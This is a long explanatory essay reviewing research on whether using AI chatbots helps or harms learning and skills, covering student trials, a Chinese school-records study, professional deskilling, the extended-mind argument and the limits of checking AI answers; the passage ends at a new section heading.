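If both students use AI for tutoring and delegation, the one who cares less about knowledge learns less than she would have without AI, and the other learns slightly more. The average gain among the Middlebury students suggests that they gained more from tutoring than they lost from delegation.

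With the same numbers, the first student could write an essay of quality 5.4 using AI as a tutor. But she prefers to delegate the writing once AI can produce an essay of about 4.0, because she values the saved effort more than the lost quality. The second student could write an essay of quality 8.1 and delegates only once AI reaches about 6.7. A student who cares about learning therefore resists for longer, but she too will delegate once chatbots are good enough. The Middlebury students used GPT-4o in spring 2025, and chatbots have since become better at writing essays and probably at explaining things, so both effects may now be stronger.

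### Does AI save time or free it for study?

The Middlebury students had little else to do in the laboratory, and both groups spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the task. Those with AI spent a smaller share of this time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching. Most students doing homework can stop when they have finished, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

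The results are less encouraging in trials where AI let people do less. Contractor and Reyes describe a laboratory session where 572 students in Nottingham studied Esperanto. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and learned no more than those without it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored the same.

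Time cannot explain everything, however. Shen and Tamkin's two groups took nearly the same time, but the programmers with AI still learned much less, so how people used that time must also have mattered.

### Working with AI or having it do the work

Contractor and Reyes define augmentation as AI working with a student, for instance by explaining a concept or commenting on a draft, and automation as AI doing the work for her. They used the chat logs to classify 61% of the AI users as augmentation users, 9% as automation users and 27% as a mixture of the two.

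Automation users handed in much better essays than the control group (+1.50 SD). A week later, when they had to write alone, that advantage had disappeared (−0.14 SD), and they scored slightly lower on the test (−0.24 SD). Augmentation users' first essays were hardly better than the control group's, but they scored higher on both the first test (+0.34 SD) and the one a week later (+0.24 SD). Only about six students (9% of the AI users) were automation users, so the results for automation are very imprecise.

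The programmers showed a similar pattern, again in tiny groups. Four let AI write all their code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the control group's 67%. Two had AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. If this pattern is real, having AI produce the work harms learning less when people go back and study it.

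These are only correlations, since participants chose how to use the AI. Perhaps students who were curious about gene editing asked for explanations and would have learned more anyway. The non-users in Liu and colleagues' second trial did much better than the control group, which shows how misleading such comparisons can be.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some people could press a button that revealed the position of one object. Using it lost them points, with a small deduction for some and a somewhat larger one for others. In the final phase, when nobody had help, the groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered help for the smaller deduction took about 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had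 never been offered any.

People who chose to ask for help also did worse in the final phase than people who didn't, placing 3.4 objects correctly per minute rather than 3.9. But this second comparison mixes the effect of the help with whatever made people ask for it. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they worked alone for a larger share of their time before asking, while the number of requests made no clear difference. That fits the idea that it is safer to think first and ask later, but people also chose when to ask, so this comparison has the same problem.

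Better evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to be steered towards one type of use. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials with students using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering students towards augmentation raised their later test scores, with gains ranging from 0.13 SD for requiring students to take notes to 0.78 SD for the structured questions about construction engineering. In the fifth, a specially designed programming tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

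The fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A message about how much help people had been requesting led them to ask for fewer complete answers and to do better later. How people use AI therefore seems to affect what they learn, but advice about using it well does not always work.

### What did the tests measure?

AI did well in a trial about unfamiliar facts and badly in trials with fractions and school maths. This may be because a chatbot's explanation of a topic such as gene editing covers much of what a student will be tested on. But if the chatbot solves a fraction problem for her, the answer won't help her with the next one, and she misses the practice that would have.

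It fits the eight-day trial less well. Nutrition is also a subject people can learn by reading explanations, yet the ChatGPT users still did worse on average. But they fell behind most on questions that required evaluation, and a person can remember an explanation without having practised evaluating anything.

The timing of the tests also differed. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, so some of the drop may come from suddenly losing a tool, and might fade. The drop might also grow, since people who practise less may forget faster. A loss found after five minutes is hard to compare with a gain found after a week, though the two do not contradict each other.

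### Making people try first

Designers could make people wait before using AI so that they think first. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2025 trial in which 334 students in Berlin studied microeconomics from a textbook. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on a later exam than those with only the textbook. Students who could use the tutor only after ten minutes of reading scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The delay brought no visible benefit. But these students spent the delay reading, while experiments on learning from failure depend on students attempting a problem.

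Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a chatbot that makes people contribute something before it will write for them. Their 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some participants used this design, called Engage-to-Unlock, in which the chatbot acted only as a tutor until the essay contained a position and at least one argument for it, then offered to write text. Others had an ordinary chatbot from the start, no AI, or a chatbot that unlocked after a set time whatever they had written.

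People who had to contribute first spent longer on the essay than those with the ordinary chatbot. Everyone then looked for errors, without AI, in eight short passages based on the same sources. The people who had contributed first finished this second task faster, so the two tasks together took them no longer. They were also faster than people whose chatbot had unlocked after a set time, and about as accurate at spotting errors, which suggests that the thinking helped more than the waiting. But the researchers recruited the set-time group separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also did not test whether anyone's writing had improved.

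Attempting questions at the start may not be enough if students then go back to asking for explanations. In Akgun and Toker (2026), *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, 89 students on a statistics course first attempted questions with an AI that withheld the answers. After normal teaching, they were randomly assigned to different ways of practising with AI for seven weeks. Because all the students attempted questions first, the trial can show which kind of later practice worked best, but not whether the initial attempts helped.

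One group of students answered questions that the AI adapted to their earlier mistakes, a second answered a fixed series of questions, and a third asked the AI whatever they liked. On the test at the end of the semester, the groups averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100, respectively. Only the gap between the first and third groups was statistically significant. The third group exchanged about as much text with the AI as the others, but spent less of it trying to remember the answers themselves.

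## What happens over months and years, at school and at work?

Researchers can test how people manage without an AI assistant after using one for an hour or a few weeks, but they can't keep a control group away from chatbots for years. To study longer periods, they mostly observe people who decided for themselves whether to use AI. Such studies make it harder to separate cause from effect, but they show how people use AI when left to themselves.

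### Better homework and worse exams

The largest study of this kind, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), uses 30 months of school records from a county of more than a million people in central China. The records cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary students. Students collected and submitted their weekly homework on a digital platform, so the researchers could estimate how long each assignment took. Almost none of the students used generative AI when the records began in September 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025, mostly through general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

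| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI | Time since starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes (from about 64) | 6–10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

(The percentages are relative to the average among students who had not started using AI.)

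Monthly exam scores fell for about six months and then levelled off, while the losses on the entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size. The monthly exams cover recent lessons, but the entrance exams cover several years of school, so a student who starts using AI a few months before an entrance exam has already learned most of the material without it. When Strömberg and colleagues included these recent starters, the average loss on both entrance exams was only 7%.

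Homework scores used to be a fair guide to how much a student had learned, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. A child whose homework is improving may therefore be falling behind without their parents realizing. Teachers could easily miss the problem too, because they usually see a student's marks in only one subject, where falls of this size are not especially rare even among students who don't use AI.

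### Comparing changes instead of levels

If researchers simply compared AI users' exam scores with those of other students, any gap might have existed before the users started. If they compared users with their own earlier scores, the change might come from harder exams or a new teacher. A method called difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing how much each group changed:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

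Suppose users' average score falls from 102 to 83 while non-users' rises from 100 to 101. The effect is (83 − 102) − (101 − 100) = −20. Measuring each group against its own starting score removes the users' two-point head start, and subtracting the non-users' change removes the one-point rise that presumably would have happened to everyone.

Students in the county started using AI at different times. Strömberg and colleagues grouped them by starting month and measured how each group's scores had changed since the month before it started. They subtracted the change over the same period among students who had not used AI by June 2025, then averaged the results across all the starting months.

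The method assumes that, without AI, the users' scores would have moved in parallel with the non-users'. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the scores moved in parallel before the users started using AI. In this county, the two groups' exam scores followed the same path during the ten months beforehand, and their averages differed by only about 0.2%. The groups also had similar family backgrounds.

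### Doubts about the dates and the size

The calculation depends on when each student started using AI, which the researchers asked in a single survey in June 2025. Teachers told students to look up the registration dates in their AI apps, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, and they didn't. Dates that were too early, they argue, would only make the effect look slower than it was. But a student who can't remember when she started might guess that it was around the time her scores began to drop, and mistakes of this kind would make AI look more harmful than it is.

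Some of the dates when students said they started using generative AI are hard to believe. One group said October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This group's exam scores had fallen by an estimated quarter or so by early 2023, when Doubao did not yet exist and students could reach ChatGPT only by getting round a ban. By June 2025, when chatbots were far better at homework, the estimated loss after five months of use had shrunk to 16%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers had adapted. Wrong dates, or some other cause of the early group's decline, would also explain the pattern.

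This matters most for the entrance exams. Only students who started by June 2023 could have used AI for two years by June 2025, and few students were using it that early. The researchers also could not check whether users' and non-users' entrance-exam scores had been following the same trend, because students take each exam only once. The losses of 24% and 18% are therefore much less certain than the fall in monthly exam scores.

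Another problem is that students chose whether to use AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* notes that many Chinese children's marks drop when their parents leave to work elsewhere, and that these children might also turn to AI. But Strömberg and colleagues found only five non-users whose average fell by more than 20% over six months. About 80% of students used AI, so such rare misfortunes can't account for an average fall of that size. The World Bank concludes that the true effect might be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

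The estimate is very large. A 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would put the average AI user at about the 8th percentile of non-users. By comparison, the World Bank cites a gain of 0.31 SD from an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria. The estimate is so large partly because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. Students differ less in their averages than in any one subject, so the same fall amounts to more standard deviations. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD, which would put the average AI user at about the 20th percentile.

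Strömberg and colleagues note that this is close to the 17% loss in Bastani and colleagues' trial with Turkish high-school students. But the Turkish loss was only 0.19 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the loss in China. The two comparisons differ because the Turkish students' scores were much more spread out relative to their average.

The loss also seems large given that students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that students who delegate their weekend homework probably delegate other tasks too and may then understand less in class.

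The differences between subjects are harder to explain. Students most often reported using AI for maths (66%) and English (55%), and only 30–40% used it for each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses, 27% on average, were in social sciences such as politics and geography. If 80% of students used AI and at most 40% used it for politics, at most half of the AI users used it for politics. If the other AI users lost nothing, that half must have lost more than half their marks to bring the average loss to 27%. Perhaps students used AI for more subjects than they admitted, or falling behind in maths left them less time for politics. Something besides AI may also have made these students do worse in everything.

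Even so, there are good reasons to believe that AI lowered exam scores, though the evidence that it lowered them by a fifth is considerably weaker. Students who reported using it for less than an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. The overall loss was similar (23%) on exams set for the whole county, so it did not depend on how individual teachers wrote or marked tests. The Turkish trial, which assigned the chatbot at random, also suggests that AI did harm.

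### Students who kept up their homework time

Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less time. They got high marks for homework and low marks in exams, as one would expect if a chatbot were doing the work.

AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. They had not already been better students, so ability probably doesn't explain why they avoided the loss. But they may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. Making other students spend an hour on their homework might not help if they spent it getting answers from a chatbot.

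These students also got better homework marks than non-users, so they were probably using AI for the work, yet they did no better in exams. So in this county, AI did little harm to students who kept working, but it did not visibly help them learn.

Students who scored in the top third before AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for those in the bottom third. Younger students lost more than older ones, and teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI.

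### Faster word problems, fewer correct answers

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used a similar method, but compared types of problem instead of groups of students. They analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online platform where students practise maths. A student can paste one of its word problems into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. For other problems, she has to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent should have fallen mainly for word problems, whereas if they had just become less patient, it should have fallen for both types.

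After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The drop was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. This pattern fits students using AI, since older students do more of their work alone.

Students might have spent less time because they had become more efficient. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues used separate data from ALEKS placement tests, which help decide which maths course new college students can take. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when students took the test unsupervised, but did not fall when they were supervised. If students had become more efficient at word problems, they would have been faster under supervision too.

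The researchers then examined what students had retained. The placement test includes some randomly chosen questions. Students usually see these questions again after a chance to practise on the platform. In 6,698 supervised answers to them, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to the odds for graph problems over eleven quarters.

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller percentage fall in the share of correct answers. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If 60% of answers were correct at first, the odds were 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. A 25% fall brings the odds to 1.125, and the share of correct answers to 1.125 ÷ (1 + 1.125), or about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, so the new share could be between just under 60% and about 46%.

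On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the same type of question rose by 85%. If 60% of answers were again correct at the start, the share would rise to about 74%. A change in the school curriculum or in who takes the test could explain a fall or a rise, but it is hard to see how it could make scores fall on supervised tests and rise on unsupervised ones. Chatbots can explain both, because students learn less when a chatbot does their practice for them and get higher scores when they can use one during the test.

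But Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. The practice data and the placement tests also came from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check whether the students who hurried through practice later gave wrong answers. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It is not obvious which result would have suited the company, since customers are unlikely to be pleased that students can get around its exercises. Still, it would be better if people without ties to McGraw Hill repeated the analysis.

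This may be difficult with newer data. The comparison works only if students can't easily delegate the graph problems to AI, but AI agents that control a browser can now read a graph and move its parts.

### What happens when schools provide the AI?

The Chinese students and the ALEKS users mostly used chatbots they had found themselves. In three randomised trials, some students had more support, either from teachers who guided their use of a chatbot or from an AI tutor designed for learning. None of these supported groups learned less than students without AI.

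- In Nigeria, students used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in after-school English classes where, as Contractor and Reyes note, teachers guided the sessions. This is the programme with the gain of 0.31 SD that the World Bank cites.
- In Turkey, the students whose tutor gave hints and withheld the answers did about as well in the exam as those without AI.
- At Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested a specially designed tutor with first-year physics students. According to Strömberg and colleagues, these students learned more in less time than students who did active exercises in class.

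In each case, teachers or researchers had a say in how students used the AI, whereas the students in the Chinese county chose for themselves. Good tutoring apps do little for students who would rather have their homework done for them. Strömberg and colleagues point out that such apps are often cheap or free in China, but most students in the county preferred general chatbots that give quick answers.

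The Harvard students were also highly motivated, so teenagers might gain less from the same tutor. The trials in Turkey and at Harvard each covered one subject over a short period, so they don't show how a good tutor would affect students over several years.

### Deskilling among professionals

Professionals who start using AI already have the skills it takes over, so they risk losing those skills (deskilling). Cash and colleagues describe a retrospective 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of how often doctors performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the doctors got an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they used the tool for some patients but not others, and found adenomas in 22.4% of those they examined without it, or 60 fewer per 1,000 patients.

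This comparison doesn't include a group of doctors who never had the tool, so we can't tell how far the rate would have fallen anyway, for instance because the later patients were healthier or the doctors busier. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors had got used to the tool pointing out suspicious spots, and looked less carefully when it was off. If so, they might recover quickly once they noticed the problem.

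A randomised trial with patent lawyers produced a more encouraging result. The plan, registered in advance as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to give some lawyers an AI drafting tool, train them to use it and let them use it in their daily work for three months. Experts who did not know which lawyers had the tool would then mark the lawyers' drafts. Google was closely involved. The lawyers' firms draft patents for the company, and the plan put twice as many lawyers in the AI group as in the control group, partly to meet Google's "product user acquisition goals".

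According to the newsletter The Signal, 133 lawyers at 11 firms took part in the study. The AI group's drafts were 0.34 standard deviations (SD) better than the control group's after ten days and 0.38 SD better after ninety. When the lawyers worked without AI at the end, the AI group was still ahead by 0.32 SD, so on average they had learned something from using it.

Most of this lasting gain went to senior lawyers, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Junior lawyers had gained the most while they had the tool, but Contractor and Reyes report that the juniors' work without it did not improve. The Signal adds that more of the juniors did well, and more did badly, than in the control group. Autor's team suggests that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn help from AI into lasting ability. An experienced lawyer who sees a better way to word a claim can probably tell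 why it is better, while a beginner may just accept it.

With only 133 lawyers, the difference between juniors and seniors is uncertain. But a law firm that judged these lawyers by the drafts they wrote with AI would have concluded that the tool was helping juniors most, even though juniors had not, on average, become better at drafting without it.

Less experienced workers can learn from AI in some jobs. *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. When the software temporarily stopped working, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it. Contractor and Reyes describe this as evidence consistent with learning. The agents may have had more opportunity to learn than a junior lawyer who receives a finished draft, because they had to decide whether to use each suggestion and could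 see how the customer responded.

### Never-skilling is harder to detect

The doctors, lawyers and support agents could all do at least part of their jobs before they got AI. People who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skills, a risk Ke and colleagues (2026) raise for medicine.

Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people with their own past performance, but this doesn't work for never-skilling. A young doctor who has always used AI might find adenomas in 22% of patients when it is switched off. She has not got worse, and she may not know that she could have been better. Researchers would see the gap only by comparing her with doctors who trained without AI, who will become hard to find if every hospital uses it for training.

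The losses among the Chinese students are probably closer to never-skilling. Their monthly exams mainly covered recent lessons, so students who had used AI for months did badly on material they had never learned. This makes the result for junior lawyers more worrying than it looks. They did not lose ability on average, but a junior who is no better at drafting after three months has lost time she was supposed to spend learning.

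### Particular skills or thinking in general?

A student who learns less geography is not necessarily a worse thinker, and none of these studies shows that AI weakens people's ability to think in general. Cash and colleagues expect AI to harm mainly the skills that people delegate to it, because basic abilities such as working memory change little with practice.

Surveys cannot show a general decline either. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* reports that Gerlich (2025) found lower scores on a critical thinking test among frequent AI users, but people who think less critically may be more inclined to use AI. Ru reports that in Lee and colleagues (2025), office workers and other professionals with more confidence in AI said they put less effort into critical thinking, but this measures how much effort they felt they made, not how well they could think without AI.

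The Chinese results do not show whether students reasoned less well or knew less. Scores fell in all nine subjects, including those for which fewer students used AI, and on the entrance exams, where a maths question may combine algebra and geometry without saying which method to use. These drops could reflect a general decline in reasoning, but a student who never learned the geometry will fail such a question however well she reasons. Gaps in knowledge can also grow, since a student who didn't follow last term's lessons will get less out of this term's.

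Strömberg and colleagues mention that delegating homework to AI could also weaken students' "cognitive endurance", which lies between a particular skill and a basic ability. Students who delegate their homework get less practice at concentrating on something difficult for a long time. If their endurance declines, they could do worse in every subject even though their memory and reasoning are as good as before. In the fractions trials by Liu and colleagues, some AI users gave up on more problems, which fits this idea. But the evidence from those trials was weak, and the Chinese researchers did not measure endurance directly.

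The ALEKS study could not have detected a general decline, because it compares word problems with graph problems, and anything that made students worse at both would cancel out. The colonoscopy study and the trial with patent lawyers each tested only the work that the AI had helped with.

To find out whether general ability suffers, researchers would need to test people on something their schoolwork or job had not prepared them for. They could give students unfamiliar reasoning puzzles before they start using AI and again several years later, or measure how quickly they learn a new subject without AI. If heavy users had only missed some lessons, they should learn the new subject about as fast as anyone else.

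## If AI can do the task, why keep the skill?

Losing a skill does harm only if the skill was still worth having. Few people today can use a slide rule, and hardly anyone minds. So even if delegating tasks to AI weakens people's skills, they may no longer need all of those skills. Which ones they still need depends partly on what AI can do.

### What AI can do now

As of late 2026, AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It proves that the equations describing fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026)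 mentions another recent result, a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers.

People still contribute to some of this work. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank, meaning equations with an unusually rich supply of solutions in fractions. The searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 in a few months, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered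 in 2006.

Neither case gives most people much reason to learn number theory. An AI can use Elkies's technique without him because it is already in the literature. Pagano was still needed in 2026, but a single mathematician guided a whole team of agents. A field can therefore need only a few experts and still depend on them for a long time.

### The case for letting skills go

People have long worried about tools that do mental work. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. He may have been right about memory, since few people now learn long poems by heart. But writing also let people build on the ideas of those who had died centuries before, and almost nobody would give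 it up for a better memory.

Calculators raised a similar worry, and researchers tested it. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) combined 54. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that calculators improved students' mathematical skills instead of eroding them. Hembree and Dessart did find an exception in the fourth grade, when children are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them. Regular use in that grade seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

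The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Inga, who wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. On their view, something counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and it can play that role outside the skull.

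If Clark and Chalmers are right, it seems odd to measure people's ability by taking their AI away. They accept that a person who loses such a tool will perform worse, but point out that the same would happen if she lost part of her brain. Nobody takes that as a reason to practise thinking without part of the brain.

### Does the argument cover AI that composes?

A common reply is that earlier tools left the most important part of the thinking to the user. Margondai and colleagues write that those tools took over storage and calculation, whereas generative AI takes over composition, as when a chatbot chooses the thesis of an essay. They give this difference as a reason AI might do harm where calculators did not, but they consider the question open.

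The difference is real, but people have long had others write and think for them. Politicians have speechwriters, and most patients leave the reasoning about their illness to a doctor. Generative AI now lets almost anyone delegate almost any task at any moment, whereas a person with a speechwriter still wrote her own letters.

AI can also influence what its user wants to write. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) use "midtended" for creation that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. Suppose someone begins a condolence letter, and the software suggests a sentence about the dead man's generosity. She hadn't planned to mention it, but she agrees with the sentence and keeps it. It is hard to say whether she meant to write that sentence, a question that doesn't come up with a notebook.

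The extended mind argument also has conditions that a chatbot may not meet. Otto's notebook is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts what he finds there without checking. He also wrote the information there himself after accepting it, although Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was essential. A chatbot on a phone is usually available and easy to consult. But most of what it tells people is new to them. Margondai and colleagues point out that people should not accept it automatically, so a careful user treats a chatbot more like an adviser than like their own memory.

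Clark remains optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which means learning to judge which outside resources to rely on and when, so even on his view people should keep at least one skill.

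Whether a chatbot counts as part of a person's mind does not settle which abilities they should keep in their head. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto, who mistakenly wrote 51st Street in his notebook. He walks to 51st Street as confidently as the first Otto walks to 53rd. If the notebook is part of his mind, his mind contains an error, and he would still have been better off if he could have noticed it.

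### Checking the answers

People often fail to notice when AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They used puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

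In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. Some worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot, which they did about half the time. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the tempting wrong answer on a random half of the puzzles, with a short, confident explanation. Those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

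| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), even though half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who got neither money nor feedback. The money and feedback helped, but these participants still accepted most of the wrong answers.

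*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is alarming mainly because the chatbot was wrong so often. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles (0.95 × 71.0 + 0.05 × 31.5), compared with the 46% they solved alone. On these figures, people do better with an assistant than without one if it is right a little more than a third of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, but almost all of the advice was wrong by design, and nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right has the same effect.

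Even the best AI models still get some easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 2.2% and 4.4% of the answers wrong on a single try. The error rate for ordinary simple questions is probably lower, because the test included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

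Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how well a typical user would check 1,000 answers. The table assumes she follows right and wrong answers at the same rates as participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Per 1,000 answers | Most accurate of the five models | Least accurate of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 22 | 44 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 18 | 35 |
| Wrong answers she rejects | 4 | 9 |
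| Right answers she rejects | 71 | 70 |

With the most accurate model, she would end up with at most 911 right answers, compared with 978 if she had accepted everything. Her checking makes things worse because right answers are so common that even a small tendency to reject them outweighs the errors she catches. People would probably trust a reliable assistant more than they trusted this one, so they should wrongly reject far fewer than 71 answers. But a user who rejects only one right answer in a hundred still loses about ten of the 978. As AI becomes more reliable, people have to judge its answers more accurately for their checking to help.

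This is a reason to have fewer people check, and to have experts do it. Their expertise matters most when an error could do serious harm. Eighteen unnoticed errors in a thousand recipes are a nuisance, but in a thousand prescriptions they might kill someone. Shaw and Nave found that participants who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. The writer Scott Young makes a related point about knowledge, arguing that doing arithmetic by hand gives people a sense of numbers that later lets them recognize when a calculator's result can't be right.

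AI can do some of the checking itself, but asking the same model again helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model in the test by Kelly and colleagues, was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and the chance that at least one of four tries would be right was 97.9%. It nearly always got the same questions wrong, so repeating a question would have revealed almost none of its errors. Other models varied more from one try to the next. Asking a second model may not help much either, because different models tended to get the same questions wrong.

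People and AI models make different mistakes. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did the reverse. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. People made more errors overall, scoring 90.8% on a sample of the questions, but they can still be a useful check on AI because their errors are different. However, this kind of checking, such as noticing that a mug has no steam, takes no education, so it isn't a reason to study.

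Checking answers with AI may not teach people to check answers alone. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true. They did better with an AI's help, but their accuracy without it did not detectably improve over the four weeks of the study. No group practised without AI, so the study can't show what people would otherwise have learned.

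As AI becomes more reliable, the need to check its work becomes a weaker reason to keep a skill. That reason has weakened most in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof that no person has read. But Lean verifies only that the theorem follows as stated, so someone still has to make sure it is the theorem they wanted.

### Choosing what to ask for

A perfectly reliable AI would do exactly what people asked, so what they asked for would matter even more. Margondai and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards specifying tasks and judging results.

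Knowing a subject helps people ask AI better questions. Young borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests telling ChatGPT to answer an economics question in the style of Milton Friedman or Paul Krugman. Someone who has never heard of either can't make that request, and won't know that the two would disagree. Young concludes that AI will make knowledge more valuable, because it will help knowledgeable people more than ignorant ones.

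This argument was stronger when chatbots needed careful instructions. Today a beginner can tell a chatbot that she knows nothing about economics and ask which schools of thought disagree about her question. In the Argentine trial, AI improved the replies of less educated people the most, so knowledgeable people don't always benefit more.

Knowledge also changes what people want, and better AI doesn't replace that so easily. Someone planning a garden can ask AI for a design and get a good one. If she has grown plants for years, she may want a corner that is at its best in February, which she wouldn't have thought to ask for when she started. AI could suggest the winter corner too, but she would still have to decide whether she cared about it, and her years of gardening help her do that.

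This reason doesn't weaken as AI becomes more accurate, because accuracy helps people achieve an aim, not choose one. But it justifies less learning than people might hope. A client can know what she wants from a house without being able to calculate the load on a beam. She needs to know something about houses and how she would live in one, and can leave nearly all the engineering to others.

### Coping when the tool fails

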